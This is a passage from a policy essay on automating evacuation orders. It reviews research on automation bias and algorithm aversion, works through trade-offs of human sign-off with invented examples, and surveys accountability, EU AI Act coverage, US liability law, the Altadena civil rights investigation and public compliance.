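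Shared software may still be the better choice if it fails less often. A large vendor can afford more testing than a small town, and it can learn from errors in every place it serves. If its software failed once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100, towns would get a tenth as many false orders. They would be safer overall unless evacuating all of them together did more than ten times the harm of evacuating them separately. Nobody has measured either number for real alerting software. According to Garcia's office, FEMA had not fully set up certification for alerting software and its users five years after Congress demanded improvements.

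Small administrative errors can also spread through a shared system. In January 2026, FEMA sent a weekly test of the national broadcast alert system with an expired security certificate, and reports of problems came in from around the country. According to the minutes of the Washington SECC, equipment that was working properly would have rejected or ignored the test. It would presumably also have rejected a real warning with the same certificate.

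A forecasting model can make the same error everywhere it is used. The fire software that CAL FIRE uses tended to underestimate how fast fires spread in timber. If every county in a forested region let that software issue its evacuation orders, the orders would tend to be late in all of those counties during the same dry, windy week.

A software error might do less harm if a separate official in each town had to approve the evacuation order. If the software wrongly told all 100 towns to evacuate, and each official independently had an 80% chance of noticing the error, about 20 towns would evacuate instead of 100. But the officials would have to check different evidence, such as a local river gauge or a call to a fire crew. If they all relied on the vendor's screen, as the staff in Los Angeles had to, all 100 might approve the order.

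## Whether a person who signs off really checks

In the example of the 100 towns, each official had an 80% chance of noticing a bad order. Experiments on people who check a machine's work suggest that this is optimistic. People often accept wrong advice from a machine even when the evidence against it is on the same screen. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, instead of checking other evidence. Human sign-off protects the public only to the extent that officials resist this bias.

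### Acting on bad advice and trusting silence

The term "automation bias" comes from research on aircraft cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied airline pilots, used it for errors people make when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People treat the machine's message as the answer and stop looking for anything else.

A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. Suppose software proposes evacuating four zones east of a fire, while crews on the radio report that the flames are moving west. A duty officer who approves the evacuation without listening to the radio makes a commission error.

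An omission error is failing to act because the machine has raised no alarm. An officer would make one by leaving a western neighbourhood unwarned because the same software shows it in green, even though dispatchers are logging calls about fires there, as they did in west Altadena. A map can easily show green over areas that burn. At an ordinary cut-off, the weakest of Dayan's three fire models missed 93% of the cells that burned.

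Human sign-off guards only against mistaken evacuation orders. The software needs approval to issue an order but not to leave a neighbourhood alone, so the approver never reviews the cases where the software misses a danger.

Automation bias is easy to confuse with justified trust. An officer who approves 95 of 100 recommendations may be careless, or those 95 may have been correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. How often people agree with a machine measures neither, so one has to look at what they do when it is wrong.

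Unlike automation bias, which makes people believe alarms too readily, alarm fatigue leads people who have heard too many alarms to ignore them. With loss of skill, the officer may try to check the map but no longer know how. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented such a loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance. Telling these doctors to be more vigilant would not help much, because they lack practice.

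### The first experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known early experiment. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the method. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge moved into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

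Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction in another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students who had no aid and watched the gauges themselves missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught each error by checking the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

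The aid still improved the students' overall performance because it was usually right. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with it and 84 without it. An emergency office that bought evacuation software might see a similar improvement and consider the purchase a success. But hazard forecasts tend to be least reliable in extreme events, so the software's few failures could come when an order matters most.

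Professional pilots also made commission errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other indicators. Nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Officials' statements about how carefully they would check an evacuation order are therefore weak evidence of what they would do.

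*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review of this research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains automation bias largely as a problem of attention. A person with several things to do stops looking at the raw evidence for the task that a machine seems to be handling. The two dispatchers on duty in Kerr County in July 2025 were answering every call, so they would have been in this position with any warning software.

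### Experts who oversee current AI

People who approve evacuation orders would often have little time to decide. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave participants only 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants then received an opinion attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

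When the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. Both figures probably understate the problem, since the cases seem to include people whose first answer was already wrong, so they had nothing to switch. Kahn and colleagues think military training made the cadets more careful, but they can't prove it. The cadets also took the test three years after the public and knew more about AI.

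Experts, too, sometimes accept wrong advice from software in their own field. For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cancerous cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images had a time limit. An answer was correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain genetic test. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger and made the experts rely more on the AI. The experts' estimates were still more accurate overall with the AI than without it.

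The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues that found much larger effects. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Evacuation software could gain credibility in the same way, by correctly forecasting a season of small fires.

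A course on AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered suggestions. Since only half the cases had altered suggestions, the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large.

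Experience in the task seems to help more. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation of breast cancer risk assessment with 20 trainee radiologists, in which the more advanced trainees were much less prone to automation bias. The size of that difference is uncertain with so few trainees. But a county emergency manager may order only a handful of evacuations in a career, while a radiologist may read thousands of mammograms, so most people approving evacuations would be closer to the less advanced trainees.

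### Why the findings conflict

Other studies find much less deference. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to review court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. They caught most but not all of the assistant's mistakes, and its advice helped them more than it hurt them. They generally did better than both unassisted reviewers and the AI alone.

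Doctors in a trial in real clinics also seem to have kept their own judgement. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments.

Part of the explanation may be that many experiments give people little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks they had no stake in. All four that found no bias used experts doing their own kind of work, and among the nine, the evidence of bias was weaker in the studies that used such experts.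 Officials who approve evacuation orders have a great deal at stake, which is a reason to expect less automation bias from them than from online workers.

Officials approving an evacuation would also find the advice much harder to check. A court reviewer can read the file and a doctor can examine the patient, but an officer at 3 a.m. may be unable to see the fire. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research indicating that people defer more as checking gets harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took a little more effort. The court and clinic results may therefore not apply to evacuations, however much the official cares.

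### Rejecting good advice

An official can also be too suspicious of software. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead.

Researchers call people's reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice "algorithm aversion". Roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, according to Medical Economics. The review *Man and machine* (2026) explains that judges often override risk scores. In one study it covers, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time. In another, people who saw an algorithm's predictions predicted better than people who did not, but considerably worse than the algorithm alone. Some judges do beat the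 algorithm, so a rule against overriding it would prevent good overrides as well as bad ones.

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials among both cadets and the public, but this can't be a rejection rate. Only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so people would have had to turn down nine out of ten correct suggestions. The figure evidently includes people who kept their first answer because it already agreed with the AI.

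Evacuation officials may tend to distrust orders proposed by software. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that most of the American emergency managers in its workshops were cautious about AI. Officials in Kerr County had been afraid to "cry wolf" long before any program advised them to raise an alarm. An official who fears an angry public has a stronger motive to block a doubtful order than to approve it. If officials do tend to distrust the software, requiring their approval might cause more missed events than false alarms.

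### What an approver adds and takes away

In an invented example, software recommends 1,000 evacuations. The danger is real in 900 cases, and the software is wrong in the other 100. An approver catches 30 of the 100 bad recommendations, misses the other 70, and wrongly blocks 45 (5%) of the 900 good ones.

| | No approver | With the approver |
|---|---|---|
| Good orders sent | 900 | 855 |
| Bad orders sent | 100 | 70 |
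| Good orders stopped | 0 | 45 |

The approver blocks 75 orders, 30 of them rightly and 45 wrongly. Sign-off does more good than harm here only if a bad order causes more than 1.5 times the harm of blocking a good one.

The harm depends on who has to move. The next table covers the riverside town and the care home from earlier, where an order prevents 20 deaths if the danger comes, and an invented intensive-care ward where moving the patients would cause 15 deaths.

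| | Deaths from one bad order | Deaths from blocking one good order | Saved by stopping 30 bad orders | Lost by stopping 45 good orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 0.1 | 19.9 | 3 | About 896 |
| Care home | 5 | 15 | 150 | 675 |
| Intensive-care ward | 15 | 5 | 450 | 225 |

Sign-off helps only on the ward. In the town, wrongly blocking one good order would lead to more deaths than stopping all 30 bad ones would prevent. The table's figures are based on blocked orders never going out, so they overstate the loss if the approver makes a phone call and releases the order ten minutes later.

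The balance also changes if the approver catches the largest errors. Suppose three of the 30 bad orders would each have put ten million people on the roads, causing about 400 deaths per order at Hurricane Rita's death rate. Stopping those three would save 1,200 lives, more than would be lost by blocking the 45 town orders. An approver should notice an order that large if the screen shows its actual size. In Los Angeles, staff approved the right zones, but the software sent the warning elsewhere.

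Delay can also do harm. In the riverside town, 25 people leave every minute once the road is full, so a ten-minute check that begins at the deadline for the decision leaves 250 people in town when the fire arrives. The same check does no harm if there are two hours to spare.

Better software does not necessarily make the approver more useful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose improved software makes ten bad recommendations in 1,000, and the approver, who now rarely sees a bad one, catches only one. If the approver still blocks 5% of the good recommendations, sign-off stops about 50 good orders and one bad one.

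None of this includes the dangers that the software overlooks. If it failed to flag 50 threatened towns, officials who relied on it as the students relied on their aid would also miss about 20 of them. Officials who watched the evidence without an aid, and did as well as the unaided students, would miss one or two.

### The Alabama hurricane graphic

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, a county emergency manager in Alabama published an inaccurate graphic, made by an AI chatbot, of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast. Bittle (2026) reports this in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, citing Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama and heard the story from a meteorologist.

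The manager had complete control over what went out, but his sign-off did not catch the mistake. Whether automation bias was the cause is less clear, because the account does not record whether he checked the graphic. He may have trusted it without looking, or looked and lacked the meteorology to see the mistake. Myers said that he wanted people to focus on the risk and that the AI "did what he wanted it to do", so he may also have had little reason to doubt a picture that supported his message.

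These possibilities call for different remedies. A reminder to check would help only in the first case. In the second he needed a meteorologist, and in the third, someone who did not share his aim.

Most emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but Bittle reports that experts believe its use is already widespread. A rule about who approves official software would not cover a manager who opens a chatbot on his own.

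### Which remedies work

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is.

Showing uncertainty belongs to the second group. Kahn and colleagues told some participants that their adviser had undergone extensive testing and others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time with the tested adviser and 4.6% with the untested one. For the public, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. A label seems to help people who know what to do with it. Showing uncertainty could also mislead an approver who doesn't know the threshold for evacuating. Such an approver might wait at a 5% chance of fire, which is ten times the chance at which the riverside town should leave.

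*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining a system's advice does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. A fluent paragraph about why a zone is in danger may persuade the officer without giving her anything to check. The emergency medical dispatchers in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) were reluctant to have an algorithm suggest dispatches at all, but if it did, they wanted to see the intermediate steps they would have gone through themselves. For an evacuation, those steps might be checking the wind reading, the fire's last confirmed position and the addresses of recent callers, each of which an officer can compare with another source.

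There is some evidence that people catch more of an AI's mistakes when they have more time. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people disagreed with an AI's wrong predictions 48% of the time when given 10 seconds and 67% when given 25. The task was predicting how well students would do, so the numbers may not apply to evacuation orders. Still, an extra 15 seconds would be a negligible delay in a wildfire or a distant tsunami, though it would use up an earthquake warning.

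Asking people for their own view before showing them the software's advice does not always stop them from abandoning a correct answer. Some participants still did so in the studies by Kahn and colleagues and by Rosbach and colleagues, which both used this practice. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so neither shows how much the practice helps. Unlike the other remedies, it might help catch omissions in an evacuation, because an officer who marks the endangered zones on a blank map before seeing the software's map might mark one that the software has left green.

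Adding a second person may help less than hoped. In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which simulated a co-pilot's other work, but a colleague in an emergency centre would be busy too. Hawaii's rule that two people must send an alert could fail in the same way if both look at the same screen.

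A second source of evidence doesn't help either if nobody consults it. The students obeyed the aid even though they had gauges that were always right. A second source is more likely to work if the official receives it without having to ask. For example, a fire crew could be required to radio in its own assessment before an order goes out. No experiment described here has tested that arrangement.

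In the same experiment, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, which is still 43%, but had no effect on omission errors.

Training with planted errors goes further, because people practise on advice that the trainer knows to be wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including such cases as a principle, but gives no test results. There is some reason to expect a benefit, since people have been found to check less when an aid is always accurate, and planted errors would keep approvers from expecting perfection.

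Planting errors in drills would also measure how well an approver checks. If an officer catches 6 of 20 false zone maps, the estimated catch rate is 30%, though with so few maps the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. The drills would need correct maps too, to measure how many good orders the officer blocks. FEMA's monthly test messages don't measure how often officers catch errors or block good orders.

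## Who answers for an order given by software

An officer who catches only 6 of 20 planted errors is a weak safeguard, but after a bad evacuation, a court, a council or a grieving family can ask her why she approved the order. Some people would want a person to give the order for this reason alone, even if software made fewer mistakes.

### The argument from responsibility

An evacuation order uses public power to tell people to leave their homes, sometimes for weeks. In California, people who go back into the closed area and refuse to leave commit a crime. Anyone who uses such power should be able to give reasons for the decision and face consequences if it was a bad one. Software can't face consequences, because voters can't remove it from office and it loses nothing when its owner loses a lawsuit. This is the argument for requiring a person to decide.

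A program can print the wind speed, forecast and threshold that produced an evacuation order. But a family that lost someone will also ask why that threshold was acceptable, and only the people who chose it can answer.

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by European science academies for the European Commission, questions whether AI has a mandate to make such high-impact decisions. The review's reason is that people settle conflicts between values through democratic debate, in which AI can't take part.

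Officials who approve a trigger in advance can fairly reply that they have already made the decision. If a mayor signs a plan to evacuate certain streets when the river reaches five metres, she is responsible for the order, whether a person or software sends it. She can explain why she chose five metres, and voters can punish her for the choice. She may even be easier to question than an official who acted on a hunch at 3 a.m., because residents could read the plan and object before the flood.

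Courts can also judge decisions made long before a disaster. The 2011 tsunami left 74 pupils of Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, Japan, dead or missing. In 2018 the Sendai High Court held the city and the prefecture liable, largely because the school and its education board had not properly planned where the children should evacuate to. Japan's Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 2019.

But nobody can weigh in advance a fact that nobody foresaw. Suppose a lorry carrying chlorine overturns on the only road out of the invented riverside town, just before the river reaches five metres. The trigger sends 2,950 people towards the gas. The mayor can answer for having no way to stop the order, but nobody weighed the danger of the flood against that of the gas, because nobody had foreseen both at once. An official on duty might have told people to walk uphill instead.

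This rejoinder holds only if an official is awake and knows about the lorry. In Kerr County in 2025, no official was in that position for most of the night. An earthquake alert leaves no time for anyone to ask about the roads before the shaking arrives. When a hurricane is two days away, officials have plenty of time to discover a blocked road, and a plan that ignored what they knew would be hard to excuse.

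The mayor's reply is also weaker if she approved a model that draws its own evacuation zones. She can defend the tests it passed and the error rate she accepted, but not the line it drew between one street and the next.

Requiring a person to approve an order doesn't guarantee that she is responsible for it, either. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Los Angeles County staff came close to that position in January 2025, when they approved the right zones but the warning reached ten million people. According to work on "meaningful human control" that SAPEA cites, a person keeps real authority only if she can understand and question the machine's advice.

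The argument from responsibility therefore supports requiring a named person who understood the decision and could have made a different one, but it doesn't show that this person must always issue the order during the emergency.

### Whether Europe's AI Act covers evacuation orders

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, includes AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid, or decides which calls they should answer first (point 5(d)). It does not include ordering the public to evacuate.

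The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) makes the gap clearer. A system that forecasts a need for emergency services falls under point 5(d) only if its maker specifically intends it to decide when or where to send them. The guidelines give three examples that come close to evacuation software:

| System | Classification in the draft |
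|---|---|
| Models how a wildfire might spread | Not high-risk |
| Interprets wildfire or flood risk to help commanders place crews in advance | Within point 5(d), but exempt as preparatory work |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and triggers the dispatch of crews, or clearly recommends where to send staff | High-risk |

None of the draft's examples for point 5(d) concerns an order to the public. On a literal reading, software that sends an ambulance to one house is high-risk but software that orders a whole town to leave is not, which would be an odd result for a law meant to protect health and safety.

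A program could still fall under the Act because of its other functions. The Commission treats several AI components as one system if their joint output serves a high-risk use. A package that ordered an evacuation and dispatched fire crews would therefore count as high-risk, even if the maker had divided the work between modules. An evacuation tool sold separately might not count as high-risk.

Annex III also covers AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to one whose maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Evacuation software is plainly meant to do that, but it must also be a component of the infrastructure.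 A program that reversed motorway lanes during an evacuation might qualify because it manages road traffic, but one that only sent messages to phones probably wouldn't qualify on this ground.

The Act does not cover the simplest triggers, such as a float switch wired to a siren. It applies only to systems that infer their outputs from data, and excludes those that only carry out rules people wrote.

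If a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires its maker to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since students in Skitka's experiment who had learned about these errors still made them.

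SAPEA reads Article 14 as a ban on high-risk systems that work with no person in the loop, even when time is critical. The article's wording is looser. Outside certain uses of biometric identification, it doesn't require a person to approve each output beforehand, so a system might comply if a competent officer monitors it and has time to veto an order before it goes out. An officer who learned of an order only after it had gone out would be much harder to call an effective overseer. Under the Commission's draft, adding a human approver doesn't by itself make a high-risk system low-risk.

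These duties don't apply yet. The July amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already in use may have longer to comply. In May, before the amendment was final, the legal newsletter datalawgy gave 2 August 2030 as the deadline for those intended for public authorities (*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

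Data protection law might apply to some evacuation software sooner. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A message broadcast to every phone in a mapped area probably falls outside this rule, since the sender needs no personal data about anyone there. An app that tracked each user's position and ordered people to leave individually would be easier to challenge.

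### American rules and alerting software

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them and provide human oversight. The rules apply to FEMA, USGS and the weather service, but not to counties, cities or sheriffs, who order most American evacuations.

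FEMA could influence counties through the software they need for IPAWS. Its inspector general once found that FEMA recommended to vendors, as "best practices", that users be able to preview and cancel alerts, but did not require it, according to HSToday. FEMA agreed to require both functions. FEMA (2024) told IPAWS users in a presentation that it was still developing a programme to test and certify alerting software, and Congressman Garcia's office found in 2025 that the programme remained unfinished. A good preview might have shown the staff in Los Angeles that their polygon was missing. But even a complete programme would certify that the software is secure and reliable, not that the orders it sends are sensible.

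State law may be a bigger obstacle to automatic orders. California's Penal Code lets listed officers close a disaster area. If software closed one, a resident charged with remaining there could argue that no listed officer had closed it. The county would answer that the sheriff did so by approving the trigger. The attorney general's 1984 opinion would help the resident, because it allows a closure only while a threat exists, which someone must reasonably determine case by case. Automatic warnings and sirens don't raise this problem because they don't close an area.

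### Who pays for a wrong or missing order

Naming a responsible official doesn't mean anyone will pay damages. Section 820.2 of California's Government Code protects public employees from liability for harm caused by using the discretion their job gives them, even badly. Section 815.2 generally extends this immunity to their employer, and section 8655 protects state and local agencies that fail to perform a discretionary duty in an emergency. A commander who weighed the evidence and waited too long to order an evacuation would probably be immune.

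A fixed trigger complicates liability because it leaves no discretion during the emergency. Under section 815.6 of the same code, a public body can be liable for failing to perform a mandatory duty imposed by a law meant to prevent that kind of injury. Suppose a county ordinance requires an evacuation order whenever the river reaches five metres. If the river reached that level, the software sent no order and people died, their families could argue that the county had breached its duty. They would have a weaker case if the county had left the decision to its sheriff.

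Federal law makes a similar distinction. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the government's immunity for discretionary decisions doesn't cover an employee who disobeys a specific rule. So a trigger approved in advance could make officials more answerable than they are now, which is a point in its favour. But that accountability also gives a county's lawyers a reason to advise against adopting a trigger, or to write "may" in it instead of the "must" that residents would prefer.

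French mayors can face criminal charges. After a storm surge killed 29 people in La Faute-sur-Mer in 2010, an appeal court gave the town's former mayor a two-year suspended sentence for manslaughter. Prosecutors had accused him of hiding the flood risk from residents, so he too was held responsible mostly for what he did before the storm.

Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the past year. If a county pays $200,000 a year, that could be the most it recovers, even if a software failure causes a whole city to evacuate. The cap doesn't bind residents, who never signed the contract, but they would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused their injury. American courts have disagreed on whether software counts as a product. A 2006 federal law protects mobile carriers from liability as long as they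 meet their obligations for handling alerts.

The EU is making such claims easier. A new product liability directive treats software as a product, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and stops companies from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It is unclear how the directive would apply to an evacuation order that never arrived, because the company would argue that the flood caused the deaths.

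Shams reviewed 27 articles and reports for *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?* and found little research on whether developers, policymakers or front-line staff should answer when an AI-assisted decision does harm. After the false alert in Los Angeles, a court would have had trouble dividing the blame among the county, Genasys and the network, even though a person had approved the message.

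### What the EU's scientific advisers recommended

SAPEA wrote its review because the EU's emergency coordination centre asked how reliable AI tools are in a crisis. The working group, led by Tina Comes, a professor at TU Delft, found that AI does well at standardised tasks with plenty of data, such as monitoring the environment for early warnings. It does worse where local knowledge matters and in new kinds of crisis, for which there is no training data. SAPEA's firmest advice is against referring morally difficult decisions and trade-offs to an AI tool.

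That advice applies to only part of an evacuation decision. Choosing how many deaths among evacuated care-home residents are acceptable to avoid a possible fire is plainly a moral trade-off, but comparing a forecast with a threshold that officials have already set is not, unless circumstances have changed since they set it.

The review recommends defining in advance where a system may operate, based on both what it can do and what it should do. An earthquake alert would fall well within such limits, but an order to empty a hospital might fall outside them even if the software forecast fires perfectly.

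SAPEA also acknowledges that there appears to be no evidence yet on how much human control different uses of AI in crisis management need, although researchers have studied the question for weapons, cars and medicine. Its preference for human control therefore rests on ethics, law and experience in other fields, and doesn't show whether an emergency office should choose sign-off or a veto window. SAPEA adds that tools already in trials, including evacuation planning algorithms, don't yet fully meet the AI Act's standards for high-risk systems, and that emergency services have not consistently tested human oversight under stress.

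The EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors responded with a six-page statement, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025). According to PreventionWeb's *Artificial intelligence in emergency and crisis management*, the advisers want a formal risk assessment and an inventory of the AI tools that national agencies may already be using. They also want people to remain at the centre of decisions, and staff to train with both AI and non-AI tools. Academia Europaea's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* explains that the risk assessment should compare AI with the alternatives. For a county like Kerr, this would mean comparing an automatic order with a decision by a deputy on night duty.

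### The civil rights investigation in Altadena

Governments must also treat people equally when they use their power. On 12 February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a civil rights investigation into Los Angeles County's response to the Eaton Fire. It focuses mainly on whether the fire department's delay in notifying and evacuating west Altadena, a historically Black community, broke state anti-discrimination laws, according to KABC's *CA Department of Justice launches civil rights investigation into Eaton Fire response* (2026).

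This was the first civil rights investigation that Bonta's office had opened into a California wildfire. The office is looking for disparate impact by race, disability or age, according to Bloomberg Government's *LA County's Eaton Fire Response to Be Investigated by Bonta* (2026). Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than others without good justification, whether or not anybody intended it. Bonta told reporters that his staff would examine the "systems and structures at play", KQED reported. This approach suits software well because it doesn't require investigators to find intent, which a program doesn't have.

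Reviewers have disagreed about this fire. Citygate's review for the fire department found no evidence of bias and reported that officials had prioritized older and disabled people. Survivors objected that its consultants relied heavily on department insiders' recollections and records. Hey SoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions* quotes Joy Chen, who runs a survivors' network and received her own alert at 5:45 a.m., more than two hours after the order for the area west of Lake Avenue. In October, a report for the governor affirmed failures by city and county agencies to plan, communicate and respond to the January fires (*State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response*, 2026). A state audit reached similar findings in December (Stone, 2026, *State audit of response to Eaton and Palisades fires echoes earlier reports*).

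A program with a good log would have settled some of these disputes quickly, because nobody would have had to rely on the memories of field staff and commanders. The log would show which reports the software received, when they arrived and what it did with them. Investigators could also run the program again, which they can't do with a commander. They could replace west Altadena's census data with data from a younger neighbourhood with fewer Black residents, leave the fire unchanged, and see whether the order came sooner. They could also run it on a hundred other fires to learn whether a gap in one was part of a pattern or chance.

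But investigators would need the exact version of the software that ran that night, and the vendor might withhold it as a trade secret. SAPEA found that crisis tools often have informal or proprietary documentation and that many models are hard to audit. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but evacuation software may not count as high-risk, so the requirement might not apply where logs would be most useful. Commanders can at least testify under oath about what they were thinking, even if they remember it badly.

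Rerunning the program might also fail to reveal unfairness in the data. If phone records undercount older people or an area has few sensors, the program will treat those people or that area badly every time, and the log will contain the same faulty numbers the program received. Investigators would have to compare those numbers with actual conditions at the time.

Software can produce unequal results even with perfect data and the same rule for everyone. If it orders every zone to evacuate two hours before a fire is due, a zone where nearly every household has a car might empty in one hour. A zone with many older and disabled residents might need three, so some of them would still be there when the fire arrived. A disparate-impact investigation could fault the program even though it treated both zones identically. A log would make the problem easy to find if someone checked it before the fire.

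### Whether people would obey a machine

An evacuation order protects people only if they follow it, so it matters whether they would follow one that came from software. There is little direct evidence on this, and Shams lists the effect on public compliance among the questions that research has yet to answer. Researchers need an experiment in which people receive the same order, but some are told that the sheriff gave it and others that a computer did.

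People seem to accept automatic warnings. When Google surveyed people who had received its Android earthquake alerts, about 85% of more than 1.5 million respondents called the alerts very helpful. But people who answer such a survey may like the service more than others do, and crouching under a table for a minute is much easier than leaving home.

People often wouldn't know a machine had given the order. A wireless emergency alert looks the same whether or not an official approved it, and J-Alert uses the same loudspeakers as the mayor. Many residents look for confirmation before they act, as Raymond Howard did in Ingram when he checked the radar. If they can confirm the message from the radar, their neighbours and the smoke, its source may hardly matter. It would matter more for a danger that nobody can see, such as a gas leak.

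Software might improve compliance by writing clearer messages. Bittle reports that emergency managers tend to use jargon and leave out information they assume the public already has. But a model could draft the text while an official still decided whether to order the evacuation, so clearer wording is not a reason to let software decide.

An obvious mistake by the software could reduce public trust in its orders. Shams cites earlier research which found that people who operate automated systems rely on them less after the systems fail at simple tasks. Residents might react similarly if software ordered people on a dry hilltop to flee a flood. If officials hid that an order was automatic, people would find out after the first bad error, and would then have a reason to doubt orders given by officials too.

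The earlier example in which a wildfire, rather than a flood, threatens the invented riverside town shows how much lost trust would outweigh the time saved. Officials there have 37 minutes after the forecast to decide. Suppose everyone would obey an official, but the official takes 60 minutes, 23 too long. Since 25 people can leave each minute, 575 are still in town when the fire arrives. An automatic order sent at once would give everyone time to leave, so it would do better unless more than 575 of the 2,950 residents, about one in five, ignored it because it came from a machine. If the official could decide within 37 minutes, everyone would get out, and even a small loss of trust would make the automatic order worse.

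## Ways to keep people in charge of the decision

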